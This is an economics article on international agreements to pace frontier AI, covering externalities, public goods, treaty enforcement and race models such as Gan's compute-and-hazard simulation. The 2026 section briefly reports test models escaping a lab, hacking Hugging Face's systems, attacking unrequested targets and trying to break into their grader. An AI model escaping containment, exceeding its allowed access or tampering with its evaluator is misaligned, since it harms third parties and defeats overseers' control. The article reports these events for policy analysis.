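# The economics of international agreements on frontier AI safety

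## Externalities, public goods and agreements between states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Under an international agreement on its safety, states would accept limits on that work, such as a cap on how fast capabilities may grow or a minimum amount of testing before release, on condition that other states accept them too. Economists approach the subject through similar, older problems, including ozone depletion, climate change, money laundering and nuclear arms. In each case, one country's conduct affected the others, and no authority had power over all of them.

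An AI catastrophe would harm the developer's own staff, shareholders and country along with everyone else. In economic terms, people can still take too much risk, even without malice or ignorance, if whoever decides how fast to develop AI bears only part of the loss.

### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account. Suppose a developer gains $10 billion by shortening its safety work to release its next model some months earlier. This also raises the chance of a serious accident, and the expected loss (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $30 billion. The developer bears $5 billion of this loss through lost customers and damage to its own business. The externality is the remaining $25 billion, which falls on people outside the company.

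The developer gains 10 from going faster and bears an expected loss of 5, so it goes faster for a net gain of 5. The total expected loss is 30, so everyone taken together would lose 20 on net and would prefer that it didn't. The developer has calculated correctly, and better information about the danger may not change its decision. It bears one sixth of the expected loss, so it holds back only when the total exceeds 60. When the total is between 10 and 60, the developer would accept a risk that the world as a whole would refuse.

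Speed also has external benefits, so the 25 has to be a net figure. If the earlier model also brought outsiders 22 in new medicines and cheaper services, on top of the harm already counted, the total would be 10 + 22 − 30 = 2, and going faster would be right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a personal example of the harm delay can do. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

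### What a government can do about it

Economists have four standard remedies. The first is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in the early twentieth century. The government taxes the harmful act at its external cost, here 25, so the developer weighs a gain of 10 against a cost of 30 and stops. The government has to estimate the harm but not the developer's gain. A firm that stood to gain 40 would pay the tax and go ahead, and on these numbers it should, because its gain exceeds the full cost of 30.

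A rule forbids the act outright, for example by banning release before certain tests. The government doesn't have to set a price, but the rule also stops the firm with the gain of 40. Since the developer nets 5 by breaking the rule, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 5 to deter it.

Liability lets victims sue after an accident, so the developer expects to pay for the harm it does. This works badly for very large accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth 500 has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth 3,000, the expected damage is 30, but the company's own expected loss is at most 5. If the accident would wipe out the company even without lawsuits, the company already faces that loss of 5, and liability adds nothing to it.

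The last remedy is bargaining, which economists associate with Ronald Coase. Outsiders would pay up to 25 to avoid the risk, and the developer needs at least 5 to give up its plan, so any price in between leaves both sides better off. Someone must first settle whether the developer has a right to impose the risk or the outsiders have a right to be free of it, and someone must enforce the deal. Bargaining also needs a small number of parties, because when there are millions of potential victims, each has reason to wait for the others to pay.

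Taxes, rules, liability and bargaining depend on tax collectors, inspectors and courts, whose authority stops at the state's border. Even a perfectly run national government would not fully correct the problem at home, because it too counts only part of the harm. If foreigners bear 21 of the 25 in harm, a government that looks after its own citizens sets the tax at 4. The developer then weighs a gain of 10 against a cost of 9 and goes ahead, and the country now imposes an externality on other countries.

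### Free-riding and the prisoner's dilemma

When one AI developer exercises restraint, everyone else benefits. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. When the benefit reaches every country, economists call it a global public good. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a global public good because a country that did nothing to reduce the risk is as safe as the country that reduced it.

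Public goods are vulnerable to free-riding, which means benefiting from others' effort or restraint without contributing. Free-riding is hard to identify from the outside. For example, the US government's institute for testing advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That gap could reflect free-riding, but it could also arise if the US government considered the testing unimportant.

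The table shows the incentive for two countries with one developer each. Each country can race (develop at full speed) or pace (hold capability growth to what safety work can match). The numbers are the same as above, and the whole external cost of 25 falls on the other country.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −25, B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5, B: −25 | A: −20, B: −20 |

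If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pacing. If B races, A gets −20 by racing and −25 by pacing. Racing is better for A by 5 either way. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets −20, although each would have had 0 if both had paced. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has one best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had chosen differently. Even if two governments sincerely agree that pacing is better and promise to do it, each would still gain 5 by breaking the promise.

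The result depends on the numbers, and much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about those numbers. Suppose that *n* equal countries share every loss equally, that racing brings a country a gain *g*, and that each country's racing adds an expected loss *L* for the world. A country acting alone races when *g* > *L/n*, but the countries together would want it to pace when *g* < *L*. An agreement is needed only when *g* lies between *L/n* and *L*. With *g* = 10 and *L* = 30, two countries would pace without an agreement, because each would bear 15 of the loss its own racing caused. Three would be indifferent, and four or more would race. Someone who believes that an uncontrolled AI system would destroy the racing country along with the rest puts that country's own share of the loss far above 10, and so would not see the table as a prisoner's dilemma. The table also describes a single decision,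 whereas real rivals meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's moves.

### Why a treaty is not a contract

Two parties like A and B could avoid racing by signing a contract if they lived under one legal system. Suppose they agree that whoever races pays the other 10. Racing alone now yields 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than the 0 from pacing together. Pacing while the other side races yields −25 + 10 = −15, which is better than the −20 when both race and their payments cancel out. Pacing is now each party's best choice whatever the other does, and any penalty above 5 would have the same effect. The contract works because a court will make a party that races pay, even if that party no longer wants the deal.

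A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so a country that expects to do well outside can stay out. Members can generally leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States has twice quit the Paris Agreement on climate. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, each hold a veto. If a treaty contained the penalty clause of 10, the country that raced could therefore refuse to pay, keep its 5 and withdraw.

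International lawyers object, with some justification, that governments keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. Economists tend to answer that governments mostly commit to what they were willing to do anyway, and that the test is a treaty that requires more than that. Because no world government can compel states to join or stay, such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A treaty between states is a Coasean bargain without a court to enforce it, so the members themselves must provide the penalties and rewards that sustain it.

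### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 an AI test harmed a company that had no part in it, which is an example of an externality. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. Amodei says a swarm of agents, AI systems acting on their own over many steps, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He grants that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.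 This is one executive's judgement, not a measurement.

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

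The signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation in game theory terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Both players in the table above would also be better off if both slowed down, yet both race.

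Amodei's essay followed in September. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. He proposed three steps that require increasing government involvement. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far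 as compliance can be verified, and this is the only step with no higher authority to appeal to.

Rival executives were quick to agree. Altman said he shared the view that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. The two governments that matter most were less enthusiastic. Romero quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. At the United Nations that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway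 declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. This account comes from Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from a group that campaigns for stricter control.

By late November, debate had shifted towards binding rules. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He noted that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. One of his principles is a speed limit on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines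 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days and may lengthen over time.

The gap between 14 days and 60 or more roughly fits the theory that a company offers less restraint alone than it would accept under a rule that also binds its rivals. This is weak evidence, since Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without any law requiring it, which one would not expect from the simple table. Some politicians think the whole approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

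On the same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he would seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that his principles include human control and independent verification, and that he conceded the world could not wait until the summit to act.

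### Who studies these agreements, and what the economists' letter said

The research comes from several fields, and researchers in one do not always read work from the others. Game theorists model the AI race and ask when rivals would hold back. Growth economists ask how much catastrophic risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Environmental economists bring some thirty years of work on why countries join or stay out of climate treaties. International lawyers know how states draft treaty obligations, check each other's compliance and withdraw.

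On 13 July 2026, economists also released a widely reported public appeal on a different matter. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories, while Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) counts fifteen. As quoted by the Associated Press (2026), the four-sentence letter warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities.

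The Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work to understand the economics of transformative AI and to set up "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer the technology towards complementing people and benefiting society. The request does not address a treaty, a limit on the pace of development or the loss of control over AI systems. Some signers hold views on those questions, and Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark signed both this letter and the employees' letter, but the laureates' signatures are not evidence that they support an international safety agreement.

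## Which parts of AI safety are global public goods

In September 2024, Chinese and Western computer scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice urged governments to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) uses one term for several kinds of work. Researching how to control a model, guarding a data centre and deciding not to train a dangerous system all lower the same risk. But one country can do the research for everybody, while each country has to refrain from training dangerous systems itself, so an agreement has to do different things in the two cases.

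### How separate efforts combine

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories try to develop the same vaccine and one succeeds. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts, as when a sea wall lets water in at its lowest stretch.

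Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort. The table shows how much of the good they provide, and how much they would provide if one of them added a unit.

| Rule | Amount provided | One more unit from the country giving 5 | One more from the country giving 3 | One more from the country giving 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best shot | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

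Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units. If the good depends on the total, an extra unit from any country helps. If it is a best-shot good, which depends only on the largest contribution, an extra unit helps only if it comes from the leader, and the other two countries' contributions are wasted unless they were trying to overtake the leader. If it is a weakest-link good, which depends only on the smallest contribution, the two larger contributors waste 4 and 2 units and would do better to use them to help the third country.

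The incentives also differ. Suppose three countries are alike, a unit of effort costs 1, and a unit of the good is worth 0.5 to each country. If the good depends on the sum of their efforts, a country that adds a unit pays 1 and gets back 0.5, so it has no incentive to do so, although the three together would get back 1.5. The leader in a best-shot good faces the same costs and benefits, and the countries behind it have no reason to contribute at all. A weakest-link good increases only if all three raise their effort together. Each then pays 1 for 0.5, so each country loses and so does the group. If a unit of the good were worth 2 to each country, they would all gain. Similar countries therefore have little reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because whoever gives less reduces its own supply. They can still get stuck at a low level, since no country gains by raising its effort alone.

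Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short much less under the weakest-link rule than under a sum, and most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

However, the ranking can reverse because countries differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a single country will probably provide a best-shot good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines. An American charity paid for the research, and the rest of the world used the result. No country meets the condition for many tropical diseases,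 because rich countries don't suffer from them. When only the combined benefits exceed the cost, countries have to share the cost, as European states do for the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

Countries can also fail to provide a weakest-link good when the weakest country is poor. Eradicating a disease, for example, requires every country to eliminate it. By Barrett's figures, the campaign against smallpox used about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. It nearly failed because some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease and richer ones gave little beyond their compulsory share.

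Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) added two categories, mutual restraint and coordination. Countries provide mutual restraint by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. They provide coordination by doing something the same way, such as measuring time. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces Barrett's table summarizing what each requires. Mutual restraint involves no financial costs for countries to share, but it is hard to enforce. Coordination needs enough participants to get started, after which each has its own reason to stay.

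The categories overlap. The benefit of restraint can depend on the total across all countries or on the least restrained country, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

### Sorting the work on AI safety

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Michael Wulfsohn, writing for the research group AI Impacts, classed the technical side of making superintelligent AI safe as a best-shot problem, like defence against asteroids. He assumed that governments would lead AI development, and expected a substantial attempt at the problem unless a race interfered. A leading company also has reason to make its own models controllable, but less reason to publish the method, since its rivals could then use it for free. An agreement would therefore have to pool money and secure publication. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an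 AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. The Venice scientists asked for independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

A safety discovery protects people only where developers use it. Although a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, eradicating polio is a weakest-link good. Similarly, publishing an alignment method does not make a model safer if a careless developer fails to use it. Even a treaty that funded research generously would need a separate arrangement to get developers to adopt the results.

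Evaluation methods are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Inventing a test is a best-shot task, because one good test can serve everyone. Covering the world's languages and uses is a summation task, because contributions from many countries add up. *Strengthening global AI safety* describes how Singapore brought in experts from across Asia to test models for regional values and languages. Developers have reasons to build tests, but they also gain from tests that their own models pass. Under an agreement, governments would fund independent tests and accept one another's results.

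The benefit of incident reporting mostly depends on the total reported, because each report adds to what others can learn. For a danger that spreads, reporting is closer to a weakest-link good, since one country that fails to report can deprive the rest of their warning. Whoever reports an incident bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while others get most of the benefit. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which let the disease spread around the world within weeks. They broke no reporting rule, because the International Health Regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI agreement that required reports only for listed kinds of accident could fail in the same way.

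*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies underinvest in preparing for emergencies because preparation is a public good, so a company that pays for it shares the benefits with others. The paper cites two precedents from other fields: health rules that set deadlines for passing on a warning, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents. Mengesha would go further and have developers, cloud companies and governments file plans in advance for what they would do in a given emergency. Some would also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

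Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief can pick the least protected copy, so security is roughly a weakest-link good, like the security of nuclear materials in Barrett's table. Suppose three developers hold equally capable models, with yearly chances of theft of 1, 1 and 20 per cent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 21.6 per cent. Halving the risk at one of the safer developers lowers this to 21.2 per cent, while halving it at the least secure one lowers it to 11.8 per cent. Developers already want to protect valuable property, but they don't count the harm a thief could do to everyone else. An agreement would set a minimum security standard for all holders of such models and might pay for those that can't afford to meet it. It would achieve little if another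 developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download.

The racing game between countries A and B was about restraint in dangerous development. It treated the harm as a sum, with each country that raced adding 30 to the world's expected loss. On that assumption, an agreement among some of the developers removes some of the danger. If the danger instead depends on whichever developer goes furthest, nine developers who stop do little more than delay it if a tenth carries on to the same point. Under either assumption, each developer would rather the others held back. An agreement has to define what is off limits, cover the countries able to do it, and penalize violations. How many countries would join is a separate problem, for which Barrett built a model of treaties. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation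 in which players who understood the stakes stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was.

Wulfsohn applied the idea of restraint to the period after superintelligent AI is successfully developed. A government that controlled it might keep the benefits for its own country or political allies, and fear of this could start a race to develop it first. He hoped a treaty might help establish a taboo against such favoritism, like the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945.

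Shared standards are a coordination good when they concern form, such as the definition of an incident or the layout of a test report. Most developers gain by using the same format as the others, so an agreement only has to pick one. A poor standard can still persist once everyone has adopted it. Barrett's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists consider inferior to alternatives. But an agreement that sets a standard for how safe a model must be needs enforcement, however technical its language, because a developer saves money and time by ignoring the standard.

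### What the label leaves out

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the public-goods framework helps with advanced AI. Its sixteen authors work at institutions in Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere, and do not all endorse every point. The paper argues that the framework is useful because it explains why markets underprovide safety, justifies public funding and points to precedents in health and climate policy. The framework also shows why a great power might provide some safety in its own interest, whatever others do, although powers that act separately could still drive one another to race.

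They also distinguish the outcome from the tools that produce it. Every country benefits from a world without AI catastrophes, but a company can patent a method for inspecting a model's internal workings or keep it secret. This partly answers the objection that safety knowledge is often private property, because private knowledge can still produce safety that benefits everyone, just as a patented vaccine can stop an epidemic. But it also limits the Venice scientists' argument, which is that AI safety is a global public good because the risk is global. That argument applies to the outcome, but not automatically to each tool.

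Safety work that also makes AI more capable is harder to share, because a state that shares it may strengthen a rival. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They list some work that states could share more freely, such as incident procedures, tests for safety properties, and shutdown mechanisms. They class technical alignment research and reliability improvements as entangled with capability, and suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the safety lessons without the sensitive details. These classifications rest on judgement, and the paper is unclear about how to classify interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It gives interpretability as an example of work that may also increase capability, but later names interpretability tools among those that could be credibly separated from capability work. An agreement that relied on this boundary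 would need someone to rule on cases, and developers would have reason to present capability research as safety research.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if everyone shares the duty, the few who build frontier AI could escape theirs. Sorting the work by type reduces this danger, because restraint and the protection of weights are tasks for the countries and companies that have the models, whatever anyone else does. Countries without frontier developers can still add to shared knowledge. Eileen Donahoe gave the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities as examples, at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Dividing the work this way doesn't settle who pays for it. Developing countries may see safety rules as a way of keeping them behind, as many saw limits on emissions, and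 climate negotiators had to accept "common but differentiated responsibilities" in response.

The framework also assumes that people want the good in question. Anomaly (2009) criticised this assumption in a generally favourable review of Barrett's book. Barrett had extended the framework to human rights and to bans on some genetic technologies, about which people disagree. Anomaly argued that economists should separate what people everywhere do want from what some moral theory holds they ought to want. AI safety includes goods of both kinds. Blomquist and colleagues compared four international statements from 2024 and found that they applied the public-good label to different things. The scientists who met in Venice meant technical safety and the prevention of catastrophe. A Chinese report included reliability and fairness, and a United Nations advisory body extended the label to the capacity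 of poorer countries to use and govern AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "People-Centered and AI for Good" as a basis for consensus, which almost any government could accept because it requires so little of them.

A narrower definition of safety avoids much of this disagreement. Gardels recounts in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the scientists had drawn red lines at an earlier meeting in Beijing against systems that replicate themselves without human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. Governments with very different ideas about free speech or fairness can agree that they don't want those outcomes. They may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent them, because a government that fears a rival's AI more than an accident may accept the risk of an accident to stay ahead.

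Better safety may also encourage developers to go faster. In the earlier example, two equal countries share every loss, and a country that races gains 10 but adds a loss of 30. Without an agreement, both pace and each gets 0. If shared research halves the added loss to 15, each country's share of the loss from its own racing is 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so both race. Each then gains 10 but bears 7.5 from its own racing and 7.5 from the other's, so it ends up at −5, worse off than before the research. If the research instead cut the loss to 9, both would still race, but each would end up at +1.

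Research is still valuable in this example, because a large enough improvement makes fast development worth the risk. In the middle case, a limit on racing would have kept both countries at 0. But a treaty that funded research without limiting the pace of development could, over some range, increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

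## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

The two countries in the earlier table could only race or pace, but real developers also choose how fast to go. Two forces push them to go faster than they would jointly choose. First, a developer that speeds up raises the risk of a catastrophe for all of them but counts only its own part of the loss. The part that falls on others is the hazard externality. Second, developers are in a contest for a prize, such as market leadership or a military advantage. Speeding up improves a developer's chance of winning, but the group gains nothing because that improvement comes entirely at its rivals' expense.

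### An early model of the race

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. If the AI does not work safely, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0.

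Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse/µ*. But lower safety also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. Teams therefore choose *s* = *µ/(en)*, where the gain equals the loss, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

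When *µ* (the importance of capability relative to safety) and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution. In this model, the only drawback of safety for a team is a lower chance of winning, so teams that don't mind losing have no reason to cut it. Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut safety.

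In the model, the teams choose their safety level once and the winner emerges immediately, so the model can't show how long a race would take or what developers would gain from an extra year.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a time dimension to the analysis. Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

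Gan assumes that each developer has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) that doubles every six months. The developer can use compute to serve customers, to make its models more capable, or to make them safer. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, so the developer chooses only the share *x* that goes to capability research, and it keeps that share constant for the whole takeoff.

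Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and it grows at the speed

speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is compute and φ(*F*) is the productivity of research. Productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff because better models help with the research. The square root means that four times as much compute only doubles the speed. A developer that spends half its compute on capability research takes 18 months to finish. It covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about 3. If it spends 25 per cent instead, it takes 22.1 months, not 36, because its compute keeps growing while it waits.

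Safety knowledge *S* builds up month by month. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet, and Gan writes it as

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The term *h* is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, which accumulates for as long as they are in use. The term *k* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

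If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In Gan's main scenario, *H* is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability is 75 per cent. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when capability is high and rising fastest.

Delay therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means they spend longer with dangerous models in use. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month the "value of a month". When developers are spending half their compute on capability research, the extra knowledge is worth 10.8 per cent a month and the extra exposure takes away 2.6 per cent, which leaves about 8.3 per cent after rounding. A month's delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about a twelfth, from 25 to about 27 per cent.

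### How much delay a developer will accept

If a catastrophe occurs, all three developers lose everything, whichever of them caused it. Otherwise, each has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth 3*B*. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Money loses 0.25 per cent of its value for each month it is delayed.

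If one developer delays by a month while the other two carry on, everyone's chance of survival improves by only 2.75 per cent. This is a third of 8.25 per cent, the unrounded value of a month, because the developer's own models account for a third of the total hazard. The delay lowers the developer's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because its money comes later, and by another 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. The gain and the loss are both 2.75 per cent, so it has no reason to slow down.

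If all three delay by a month, they get the full 8.25 per cent. Nobody falls behind, so the odds of winning the prize stay the same and they lose only 0.25 per cent. The benefit is 33 times the loss. A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer, would therefore extend the delay until the benefit of another month fell to 0.25 per cent.

Gan calls the value that a month must reach before developers accept the delay a "hurdle". For racing developers it is

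racing hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds (0.075 per month), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). With three developers this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only the 0.25 remains.

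### What the model gives

The table shows Gan's results for his main scenario. He reports all the figures except the 37 months, which follow from his formula for the length of the takeoff.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
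| Racing, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 per cent is more compute than a racing developer spent on capability research at the start. The result therefore depends on companies doubling their compute every six months for nearly six years while using hardly any of it to build better models. Gan assumes this growth. If investors lost interest in a slower industry, the same rule would take much longer to reach the end.

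The common rule adds 51 months to the 18 months that developers take when they race. If it can add at most 12 months, the probability of a catastrophe falls to 47 per cent, which is a large improvement but leaves most of the danger.

The common rule is the best single limit for the three developers, but it may not be the best one for the public. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify going more slowly, and the benefits of better models to customers, which would justify going faster.

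The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether he removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

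The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only one third of the hazard needs a reduction three times as large to offset any loss of its own, including lower odds of winning the prize. A 2.5 per cent loss from falling behind therefore takes a 7.5 per cent reduction in the hazard to offset. Removing either force removes much of the danger, and an agreement that weakened one would also reduce the damage done by the other.

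Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 per cent. The contest accounts for 69 per cent of this gap if he removes it before the hazard externality and 20 per cent if he removes it afterwards, an average of 44 per cent. The hazard externality is therefore the larger cause on average in this milder case.

### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

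These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan uses the group's estimate that a system of government-capped risk would lower the probability to 40 per cent to set how fast safety research reduces the risk. The growth of compute, the size of the prize, the discount rate and the timing of the danger are his own assumptions. Gan reports that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code for the working paper, and that he checked the output.

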